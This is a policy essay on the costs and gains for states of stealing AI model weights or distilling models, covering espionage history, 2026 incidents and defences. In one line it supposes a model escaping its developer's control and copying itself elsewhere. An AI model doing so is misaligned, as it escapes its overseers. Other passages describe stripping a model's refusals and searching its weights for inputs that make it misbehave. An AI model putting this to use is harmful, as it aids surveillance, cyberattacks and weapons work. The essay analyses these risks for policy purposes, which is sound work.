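For most American allies, stealing a model would still be a strange response to the fear of a cut-off. A European government caught doing so would put its intelligence ties and chip supply at risk, and it can legally download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. A near rival such as China has plenty of reasons to steal, but fear of a broken promise isn't one of them, because nobody has promised it the newest American models. The commitment problem adds most to the temptation to steal when a state depends on foreign models, cannot afford to build its own and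 is already on bad terms with the producer, because such a state has the least to lose by getting caught.

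## What a state gains by stealing model weights

A state that depends on foreign models and is already on bad terms with its supplier risks little by stealing one, but it may not gain much. The third premise, that taking a model costs less than building one, almost certainly holds for weights. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) says that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The value of the theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than one the state could download for free, and on whether the state can run the stolen model, which is the fourth premise.

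### The motives that hold for a state

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, lists reasons an attacker might have. Two have little to do with states. Activists might publish a stolen model on principle, and a model that had escaped its developer's control might copy itself to another computer. A government probably wouldn't publish a stolen model, since that would expose it as the thief.

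Selling the model's services to the public would not be profitable either, because the thief would still have to cover the cost of every answer. Suppose OpenAI can produce a million tokens for $5 and the thief, who has fewer chips and fewer customers, needs $8. OpenAI can charge $7, make a profit and leave the thief with no customers. If the stolen model was one that OpenAI had not yet released, Banerjee expects the company to release it and undercut the thief again. His argument is weaker in countries where American developers do not sell, but a thief there would still have to compete with open-weight models, which anybody can host.

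Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy of a frontier model's weights, though he doubts the weights are worth much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

Using the model without safeguards is a much better motive. A state could train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make developers careful. But a state can also privately strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so theft gains it only the difference in ability between the two models. That difference is probably largest for finding unknown software flaws.

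Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if the model speeds up AI research. His example is a hypothetical GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's researchers five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. This motive applies to a near rival that does its own frontier research, while a dependent state would gain only early use of the model.

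The list leaves out a motive that could matter to an intelligence service. Someone who holds a model's weights can use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, which is much harder to do through a provider's servers. If an adversary's ministries and armed forces rely on that model, the thief could learn how to mislead it. The advantage would last as long as the adversary kept using the model or a close relative, even if better models had come out.

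### What the weights leave out

Weights reveal a model's architecture, the way its layers of processing units fit together. Banerjee expects them to reveal little else that would help a thief build the next model, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. A thief could then ask the model for the trade secrets in those documents. A reader of the post doubted that current models contain such secrets, but thought a thief might work out some of the training data.

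Banerjee points out that an attacker who can reach a model's weights has probably also taken many of the developer's research secrets. These secrets would stay useful for longer than the weights, but only to a state that can train large models.

A state that steals the weights also needs chips to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64, which would cost $2 million to $3 million at the same price per chip as a 100,000-chip cluster costing $3 billion to $5 billion. An intelligence agency that wanted to run ten copies of a model of that size to look for software flaws could therefore buy the chips for perhaps $30 million, which almost any government can afford. The leading closed models may need more chips.

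Using the model across an economy would take far more chips. Suppose a country has 10 million office workers, a tenth of them use the model at any moment, and each set of 64 chips serves 1,000 people at once. The country would then need 1,000 sets, or 64,000 chips, which would cost $2 billion to $3 billion. At the ratio of power to chips in Leicht's plan for a joint frontier project, they would draw more than 100 megawatts. The assumptions about workers and users are invented, but even a much more efficient system would need thousands of chips.

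A country that already runs open-weight models on that scale could load a stolen model onto the same machines. Its engineers might have to rewrite some of the software, particularly if the developer had tuned the model for chips the country doesn't have. A country that relies on hosted access has no such machines, so if its supplier cut it off, a stolen model would do almost nothing for its economy until the country had bought or rented the chips to run it. By then the model might be out of date.

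So the fourth premise holds for a few secret uses in nearly any state, but for use across a whole economy it holds only in states that already have a lot of computing power. Those states have less need to steal weights, because they can already run the best open-weight models for everybody.

### The value of a model that does not improve

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft while other models improve, including those the state could have used without stealing. By contrast, guaranteed access to the newest models keeps a state at the frontier.

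In the imaginary trillion-dollar economy, the yearly benefit of the newest AI grows by $10 billion every year. Suppose the country steals the newest model when its best alternative is *L* years behind. At first, the stolen model is worth $10*L* billion a year more than the alternative. The alternative improves at the usual pace, so after *t* years the difference is $10(*L* − *t*) billion a year. After *L* years the alternative has caught up and the difference is zero.

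On a graph, the advantage is a triangle that is *L* years long and starts at a height of $10*L* billion a year. The total gain is its area:

½ × *L* × 10*L* = 5*L*² billion dollars

| Lag of the best alternative | Advantage on the day of the theft | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | $2.5 billion a year | $0.3 billion |
| 177 days | $4.8 billion a year | $1.2 billion |
| 12 months | $10 billion a year | $5 billion |
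| 24 months | $20 billion a year | $20 billion |

Doubling the lag quadruples the gain, because the stolen model starts with twice the advantage and keeps it for twice as long. A thief therefore has far more reason to steal an unreleased model. If open-weight models are three months behind the public frontier and the developer's private model is three months ahead of it, stealing the private model gives the thief a six-month lead worth about $1.25 billion, four times the gain from stealing the public model.

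The same country would gain $2.5 billion a year from guaranteed access to the newest models if its alternative were models three months behind. To gain anything close to that from theft, it would have to keep stealing. Even if it stole the newest model every three months, it would gain about $0.3 billion each time, or about $1.25 billion a year. This is half the value of guaranteed access because each stolen model loses its whole advantage before the next one arrives.

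The formula overstates the gain from theft in several ways. It assumes that the whole economy starts using the model on the day of the theft and that the model costs no more to run than the alternative. If the country needs time to set up the model, its remaining advantage is both smaller and shorter. A one-month delay cuts the gain from a three-month lead by more than half, from about $310 million to $140 million, but cuts the gain from a twelve-month lead by only 16 per cent. If only a tenth of the growth in benefits needs the newest model, which may be more realistic for ordinary economic work, a three-month lead is worth $31 million.

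The calculation also leaves out the benefits of being ahead of rivals. A state that used a stolen model to break into an enemy's networks might gain more from three months of superiority than its economy gained in a year.

### When AI speeds up research

If AI research speeds up 1.7-fold everywhere and alternatives stay three months behind, the gain from the theft rises by the same factor, from $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion, because the benefits of AI grow faster. The gain remains small because the alternatives still catch up that soon.

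The gain would rise much more if the leader pulled away. The follower described earlier, whose own research did not speed up, ended the year 11.4 months of ordinary progress behind. If every alternative open to the thief were that far behind and still improving at the ordinary pace, stealing the leader's newest model would bring the country about $4.5 billion, roughly fourteen times the original figure. The lags measured in 2026 show no clear sign that the leader is pulling away, at least among released models.

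A near rival could also use the stolen model to improve its own models, and it would keep those improvements after the stolen model went out of date. Suppose the rival's own AI gives it a research multiplier of 1.3 and the stolen model raises that to 1.7. If the difference shrinks evenly to zero over three months, it averages 0.2, and the rival gains 0.6 months of ordinary progress. If its later models all stay that far ahead of where they would have been, the theft is worth about $0.5 billion a year for every trillion dollars of GDP. Within a year, that would exceed the snapshot's total value.

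If Banerjee's fivefold multiplier applies and the rival's own AI gives it no help, the average difference is 2, so the rival gains six months of ordinary progress over the same three months. That could decide a close race. But a laboratory without enough chips to run the extra experiments would get much less than a fivefold gain from the same model.

### Failure, detection and retaliation

The gains described so far assume that the theft succeeds and goes unnoticed. A government deciding whether to try it would multiply the gain by the chance of success, then subtract the cost of the operation and the expected harm from getting caught.

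Suppose an attempt costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that, whether or not it succeeds, the victim's government has an even chance of finding out and would then impose sanctions costing the thief $1 billion. The expected cost is $550 million. The attempt is worthwhile for a twelve-month lead, which has an expected gain of $1.5 billion, but not for a three-month lead, which has an expected gain of only $94 million. With these invented figures, the trillion-dollar country breaks even when its alternatives are about seven months behind.

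A state that is already under sanctions and expects no more would count only the $50 million, so it would break even with a lead of a little over two months.

The chance of detection depends on what the thief does with the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a secret response only after a particular phrase. If the developer suspected that somebody was selling the model under another name, it could enter the phrase and check for the response. This works only if the developer can send the model a question. The test would not catch a state that kept the model inside its intelligence service, though a defector could still tell Washington about it.

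A successful theft might also be hard to repeat, because the developer would tighten its security once it found out. Banerjee thinks attackers may have only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. If a state believes it has only one chance, it has a reason to wait for a more valuable model.

### What espionage did for East Germany

Economists can rarely measure what stolen technology is worth, because intelligence agencies keep their records secret. East Germany is an exception because a database from its foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used this database to study the years from 1970 to 1989. They estimate that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if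 it was 35 per cent of the West German level with espionage, it would have been about 30 per cent without it.

Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the design. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information with dates, sources and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether sectors that received more information over three years narrowed their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity over the next three. Total factor productivity measures how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They controlled for patenting, the initial gap and lasting differences between sectors.

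An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, narrowed the gap by about 7 per cent. Spies might have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up or fall behind anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only changes in the flow of information that came from long-serving informants, or from informants who had stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the information, and found no similar effect.

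It is clearer that East Germany benefited overall than by how much. The 2017 version of the paper estimated that East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 6 per cent lower without espionage, less than half the drop estimated in the published version.

Sectors close to the West German level gained the most. The estimated effect of a given amount of information was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the largest. In the latter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what the spies brought them. If AI is similar, a near rival would gain much more from a leader's research secrets than a dependent state would.

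In electronics, East Germany's huge espionage effort slowed its decline relative to a fast-moving leader but could not reverse it. About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector related to computers and electronics. In November 1986, for example, the firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the intelligence service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered relevant technology in 1988. Yet West German productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, it would have reached 6.6 times.

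Most of what they delivered seems to have been useless. The estimated gains came mainly from items the service rated "very valuable", fewer than 3 per cent of those it assessed. Espionage also reduced East Germany's own patenting, probably because firms did less research when they could order stolen research instead. A state that came to rely on stolen models might neglect its laboratories in the same way and then be unable to make progress if the thefts stopped.

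Even so, the espionage seems to have been worth far more than it cost. Glitz and Meyersson estimate its benefits in 1988 at 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. The service's last head put its yearly operational budget at 13.5 million Deutsche Mark plus 17.5 million East German marks. Glitz and Meyersson advise caution about these figures, but the espionage would have paid for itself even if the costs were many times higher.

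The East German case is most like the theft of AI research secrets, which also arrive as documents and need skilled people to interpret them. But East Germany received steady deliveries for 20 years, whereas stealing one set of weights yields a single delivery. It also faced a trade embargo that blocked most lawful ways of getting the technology, while a lagging state today can download a good model.

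### The limits of imitation

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, are more sceptical of what theft can achieve. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become too complex to copy from plans and data alone. Before the First World War, Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's revolutionary HMS *Dreadnought*. China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, especially its engines, despite extensive cyber espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and organisations, which cyber espionage cannot capture.

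Gilli and Gilli's argument is consistent with the East German evidence, since East Germany gained from its spies but was still far behind after two decades. It also fits Meta's struggle to reach the frontier with plenty of chips but too few leading researchers. A state that stole a training manual could easily do worse than Meta.

Most of the argument about the limits of imitation does not apply to model weights because, unlike the plans for a fighter jet, they are the finished product. Imitation is still difficult when the thief wants to build a successor model or make the chips. These limits give a near rival a reason to steal weights as well as secrets, since the weights work even if the rival's researchers cannot reproduce them.

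### Thefts from AI companies so far

In the best-documented case of AI espionage, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. While setting up a company in China, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, rather than model weights. The conviction supports the view that know-how and hardware designs are worth stealing, but it is weaker evidence of what a state would do, because Ding also stood to profit personally.

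Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including through Microsoft's email systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Weights have leaked without a break-in. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had put a version of one of its older models online.

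The incidents of 2026 do not clearly change that finding. In spring, Anthropic investigated how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its suppliers, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. They had used the model, which is not the same as taking its weights. In September, people used Claude to break into ChatGPT, but *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that this was part of a bug-hunting programme.

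The most ambiguous case is Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals broke into it twice in October. They took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data, which could have included weights. But at least one large customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Any weights worth stealing would more likely have been versions customers had adapted than a frontier developer's newest model.

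Criminals seem to prefer stealing access to a model over stealing its weights. Greig describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's account with a model provider, use it at the company's expense and often resell the access. Some victims ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. With a hijacked account, the thief needs no chips and always has the provider's current models, so for many purposes it is better than a stolen file. A state could also use a hijacked account, but the provider could read the state's questions and close the account. Copying a model by training another on its answers also requires no break-in, and Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that Chinese companies are already doing this.

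The lack of a confirmed case could mean that states have not tried, have failed, or have succeeded quietly. Strong defences are an unlikely explanation. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that neither company could reliably keep out skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that the reviewers had not had access to its internal systems, but it had conceded much the same weakness in its own risk report in August.

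A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none of five thefts had become public would be about one in three. The public record is therefore good evidence against dozens of thefts, but poor evidence against one or two.

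## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Copying a model through its answers is easier to detect than stealing its weights because every question passes through the provider's servers. American companies and agencies have therefore described the copying in some detail, though Chinese officials and many researchers dispute how much it matters.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. After reading "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 95 per cent and Sydney 4 per cent, and a student learns more from those numbers than from the word "Canberra" alone. Companies that sell hosted access don't usually reveal enough of these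 probabilities to train a student this way. Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which the student learns to predict the text of the teacher's answers.

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It sends the teacher a million faulty programs, keeps the repairs that work, and trains the student to reproduce them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the training rewards its successes. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade attempts for this stage. The teacher's most useful answers include its reasoning, the step-by-step working that comes before the reply. Providers often hide this reasoning, and Lambert suspects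 Google stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation.

Anyone with an account can do all of this without ever having the teacher's weights.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they also use one another's models for training. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early training data for its own model. The dispute is more about permission than technique, since American providers generally forbid customers to build competing models from their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China at all.

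### What a copy costs and what it lacks

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from its reasoning model R1. The results below, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), give a fair idea of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a science exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
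|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored almost a third lower on GPQA. A copy that nearly equals the original on one test can therefore be much worse on another.

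The answers themselves are cheap. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. That many output tokens would cost $100,000 at $25 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. Lambert estimates that two Chinese companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. At the same price, those tokens would cost roughly $4 million to $10 million, while developing a closed model costs hundreds of millions.

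But the copier also needs a good model to train, chips to train it on and people who know how to do it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not for the tenfold disadvantage that many Chinese developers have. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a quarter, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do as well as one with four-tenths could without distillation. The saving is larger for a company that wants only one narrow ability.

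A thief who takes the weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer. A copier gets only an approximation of the abilities its questions covered, and it can't question a model that the developer keeps private. But a copier doesn't have to break into the developer's systems, and it can start again whenever a better model comes out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during one copying campaign, the copier redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

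The third premise, that copying costs less than building, therefore holds for distillation, but mostly for companies that can already train large models. Distillation saves them part of the cost of their next model, but they still have to build it.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

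A larger accusation followed in June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

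The broadest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from America's signals intelligence agency, civilian cybersecurity agency and federal police (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

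Accusing a government of knowing about the copying is much weaker than accusing it of directing the copying. The agencies published no evidence that the government knew, but by September any government that followed the news knew about the allegations.

### Transfer stations

The agencies say the companies reached American models partly through a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station passes a customer's requests to the provider from outside China and sends back the answers.

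Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a resale market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories, at prices as low as a tenth of the official ones. Some of the discount comes from cheating customers. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested 17 resellers and found that many secretly substituted other models. The resellers' "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real model scored 84 per cent. A company that trained its own model on answers bought from resellers might therefore have copied a worse model than the one it paid for.

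Some Chinese developers also say that resellers keep customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Nobody has verified how common this is. If it happens, a company could train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself, and Anthropic would see only ordinary customers' questions.

### Dates that do not fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both, which could have been trained on the newer models' answers.

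| American models on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May, July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
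| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two names, GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano, probably refer to smaller versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, but that wouldn't explain Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September, well after the middle of the year. The discrepancies could be drafting errors, and they don't clear DeepSeek. But the list explains very little about the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington. The evidence about R1 is older. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, yet o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, isn't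 on the agencies' list.

The case against Moonshot has a different problem: the company had little time with Fable 5. It announced K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Anthropic restored Fable 5. Including the three days before the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for about 18 days.

That was long enough to collect a training set. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts a typical set for supervised fine-tuning at around a million prompts. At the pace Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, Moonshot could have gathered a million answers in two days. If each answer was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, the set would have cost $500,000 to $1.25 million at Fable's list price of $50 per million tokens.

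Moonshot probably didn't have enough time to do much with the data. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning, and Lambert concludes that Fable 5 likely had no impact as K3's teacher. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Both could be right if Moonshot used the data for minor refinements late in training. Most of K3's ability must have come from earlier work, perhaps including the distillation of older Claude models, which the agencies say Moonshot had been doing since at least mid-2025.

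### The replies from China

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop before publication, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from 27 July, the Chinese ministry dismissed the charges as lacking any actual evidence and said that Washington was ignoring the extremely short interval between the American and Chinese releases. That is a good argument about Fable 5 and K3, but it doesn't answer the charge against MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic says it watched while MiniMax was still training its model.

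Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance.

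The Commerce Ministry is right that American companies also distil Chinese models. But Thinking Machines used a model that Moonshot had published, whereas Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies used fake accounts to reach a service that was closed to them. The ministry did not mention the accounts in either of its statements. A stronger complaint about double standards is that the American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking.

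### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Researchers outside government mostly reject the idea that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought MiniMax and Moonshot had used Claude enough to improve the later stages of training, but warned that a stronger teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a frontier model's answers is an efficient way to start developing a student's reasoning, but thinks losing those answers would not greatly hamper the Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the loss would be a temporary setback, and that independent companies would suffer most because large technology firms have plenty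 of their own data.

Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and in that stage the student has to generate most of the attempts itself. A company with too few chips to do this can't make up for the shortage by collecting another model's answers.

The agencies base their opposite conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies found the answers worth having, but not how good their models would have been without them. Only the companies could find out, by training the same model with and without the answers. The agencies may hold intelligence they can't publish, and Lambert, who builds open models, has an interest in keeping distillation acceptable. Even the White House has not claimed that copying produces an equal model, and in April Kratsios wrote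 that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

On the published evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers money and some time, especially when they move into a field where American models are far ahead. They would probably still be fairly close behind without it, though nobody has a good estimate of how many months it saves them.

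### Defences

The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn with other providers. A single request to analyse sales data looks innocent, so detection depends on spotting patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Copiers respond by mixing their requests with unrelated traffic and replacing accounts as they lose them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

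Altering the answers has had mixed results in experiments. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of this defence and found that most gave little protection against even the simplest copier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) did better by rewriting the teacher's reasoning, which cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent without making the teacher worse. But some versions need a lot of computing power, and the experiments mainly covered supervised fine-tuning. A provider can also put a hidden statistical mark in its answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that this can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it.

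Secretly giving worse answers could also hurt honest customers. Suppose a foreign justice ministry sends 200,000 similar court records for summary through a local reseller. The provider might mistake this for distillation and return worse summaries, and the ministry would have no way of knowing. A government that already worries about losing access would then also have to worry about the quality of the answers.

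Just Security doubts that technical defences can be enough while copiers face almost no penalty. It proposes export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by financial sanctions if they continue copying, and accepts that China might retaliate by restricting critical minerals. A developer could instead withhold its best model from customers, but it would lose the revenue.

### What the copying says about demand

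If the accusations are broadly true, companies that Anthropic had barred from its service used it tens of millions of times anyway. This is good evidence of widespread demand but poor evidence that anyone would pay heavily, because the companies may not have paid much. Smugglers of restricted goods normally charge more than the legal price, whereas transfer stations sell Claude at up to 90 per cent off. Even at list price, the answers that MiniMax and Moonshot collected would have cost about $10 million at most.

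Ordinary business reasons could explain nearly all of it, without any order from Beijing. Lambert points out that a company with money but too few chips can use an American model to rent more computing power. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude's coding agent for its own programming. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, and a better model helps attract customers and investors.

The Chinese state can still benefit. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. A near rival's government may therefore get some of what it wants from the frontier just by leaving its companies alone. Most dependent states have no companies that could do this for them, but they can download the Chinese models for free. That leaves them little reason to run a distillation campaign unless they want a narrow ability that the published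 models lack.

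## How capability spreads beyond the first buyer or thief

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, abilities that it may have partly copied from Claude became available to every government, company and criminal group with enough chips. Under the fifth premise, a state that had acquired a model could likewise pass it on cheaply. A state that buys only hosted access has no weights to pass on, and can at most resell the use of its account until the provider closes it. A state that holds the weights can copy them, but it usually gives something up by sharing them.

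### Copies cost almost nothing

A state that gives an ally a copy of a model still has the model, whereas giving away a missile leaves it with one fewer. The ally can also make further copies that work just as well.

The copying is also quick. Kimi K3's released weights are a 1.56-terabyte file (Willison, 2026), which can be downloaded in three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The file is that small because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about half a byte each.

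Each new holder is another place from which the file can leak, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. If every holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing control of its copy, through a spy, a careless contractor or an official who wants money, then with ten holders the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40 per cent.

Chips don't spread this way, because every recipient has to get its own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) to run the model efficiently, but the chipmaker AMD got it working on eight of its own. At the price per chip used earlier, eight would cost $240,000 to $400,000, so a criminal gang could afford to run a slow copy for its own use. A government that wanted to serve a whole civil service would still need thousands of chips.

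### What a holder gives up by sharing

If a state uses a stolen model to break into its neighbour's networks, its advantage lasts only as long as the neighbour has nothing as good. If the state gives a copy to an ally, that copy may end up with the neighbour or the original developer. The developer could then confirm the theft, warn its customers and tighten its security before the thief's next attempt.

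Sharing the weights also gives up leverage. A state that ran the model on its own machines and sold access to it could cut a customer off during a dispute, as Washington cut off foreigners in June. Once the customer has the weights, the supplier can only withhold the next model. But running the model for customers takes a lot of chips, so a state that is short of them may have only the weights to sell.

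A stolen model file is hard to sell because the first buyer can resell it. A buyer that paid $100 million could offer copies at $50 million and profit from the third sale on, and its own customers could then undercut it. The thief therefore has to charge the first buyer a great deal or sell to many buyers at once, which makes exposure more likely. Buyers also risk fraud, as customers of China's cheap Claude resellers found.

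### Keeping, selling and publishing

A near rival that steals an unreleased model has the strongest reasons to keep it secret. It wants to overtake the leader or find software flaws that its opponents haven't patched, and the model is less useful for either purpose if others have it too. It can help its allies without giving them the weights, for example by sharing a few of the flaws it finds. Its own laboratories could also train new models on the stolen model's outputs, including all the word probabilities that commercial providers hide. If they then published those new models, some of the stolen capability would spread worldwide, and the theft might never be discovered.

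A poorer state is more likely to sell a model it has stolen. A customer with a $100 billion economy would gain a tenth as much from the model as the imaginary trillion-dollar country. That is about $31 million if the best free model is three months behind the stolen one, and $500 million if it is a year behind. Suppose each sale has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the thief to $1 billion in sanctions, an expected cost of $100 million. The thief would then lose money selling a model with a three-month lead, break even at a little over five months, and make a large profit at twelve.

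A state that already faces every sanction its enemies can impose risks almost no further punishment for selling a model, so it might sell one for a few million dollars. It could also take payment in oil, weapons or chips. Pakistan gave North Korea nuclear technology in exchange for ballistic missile technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*.

A company that publishes a model built partly by distillation gives up much less, because its rivals could have queried the same American model and copied the same abilities. The company may want to hide how it trained the model, but advertising the model itself attracts customers and investors. Anyone can then download it openly under a licence, so publication reaches far more people than secret sales could, although the published model only approximates the American original.

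### The nuclear black market

The best-known thief to become a supplier is the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) identifies him as the mastermind behind both the theft of the centrifuge designs that let Pakistan build its bomb and the later sale of nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. (Centrifuges enrich uranium to the level that a bomb needs.)

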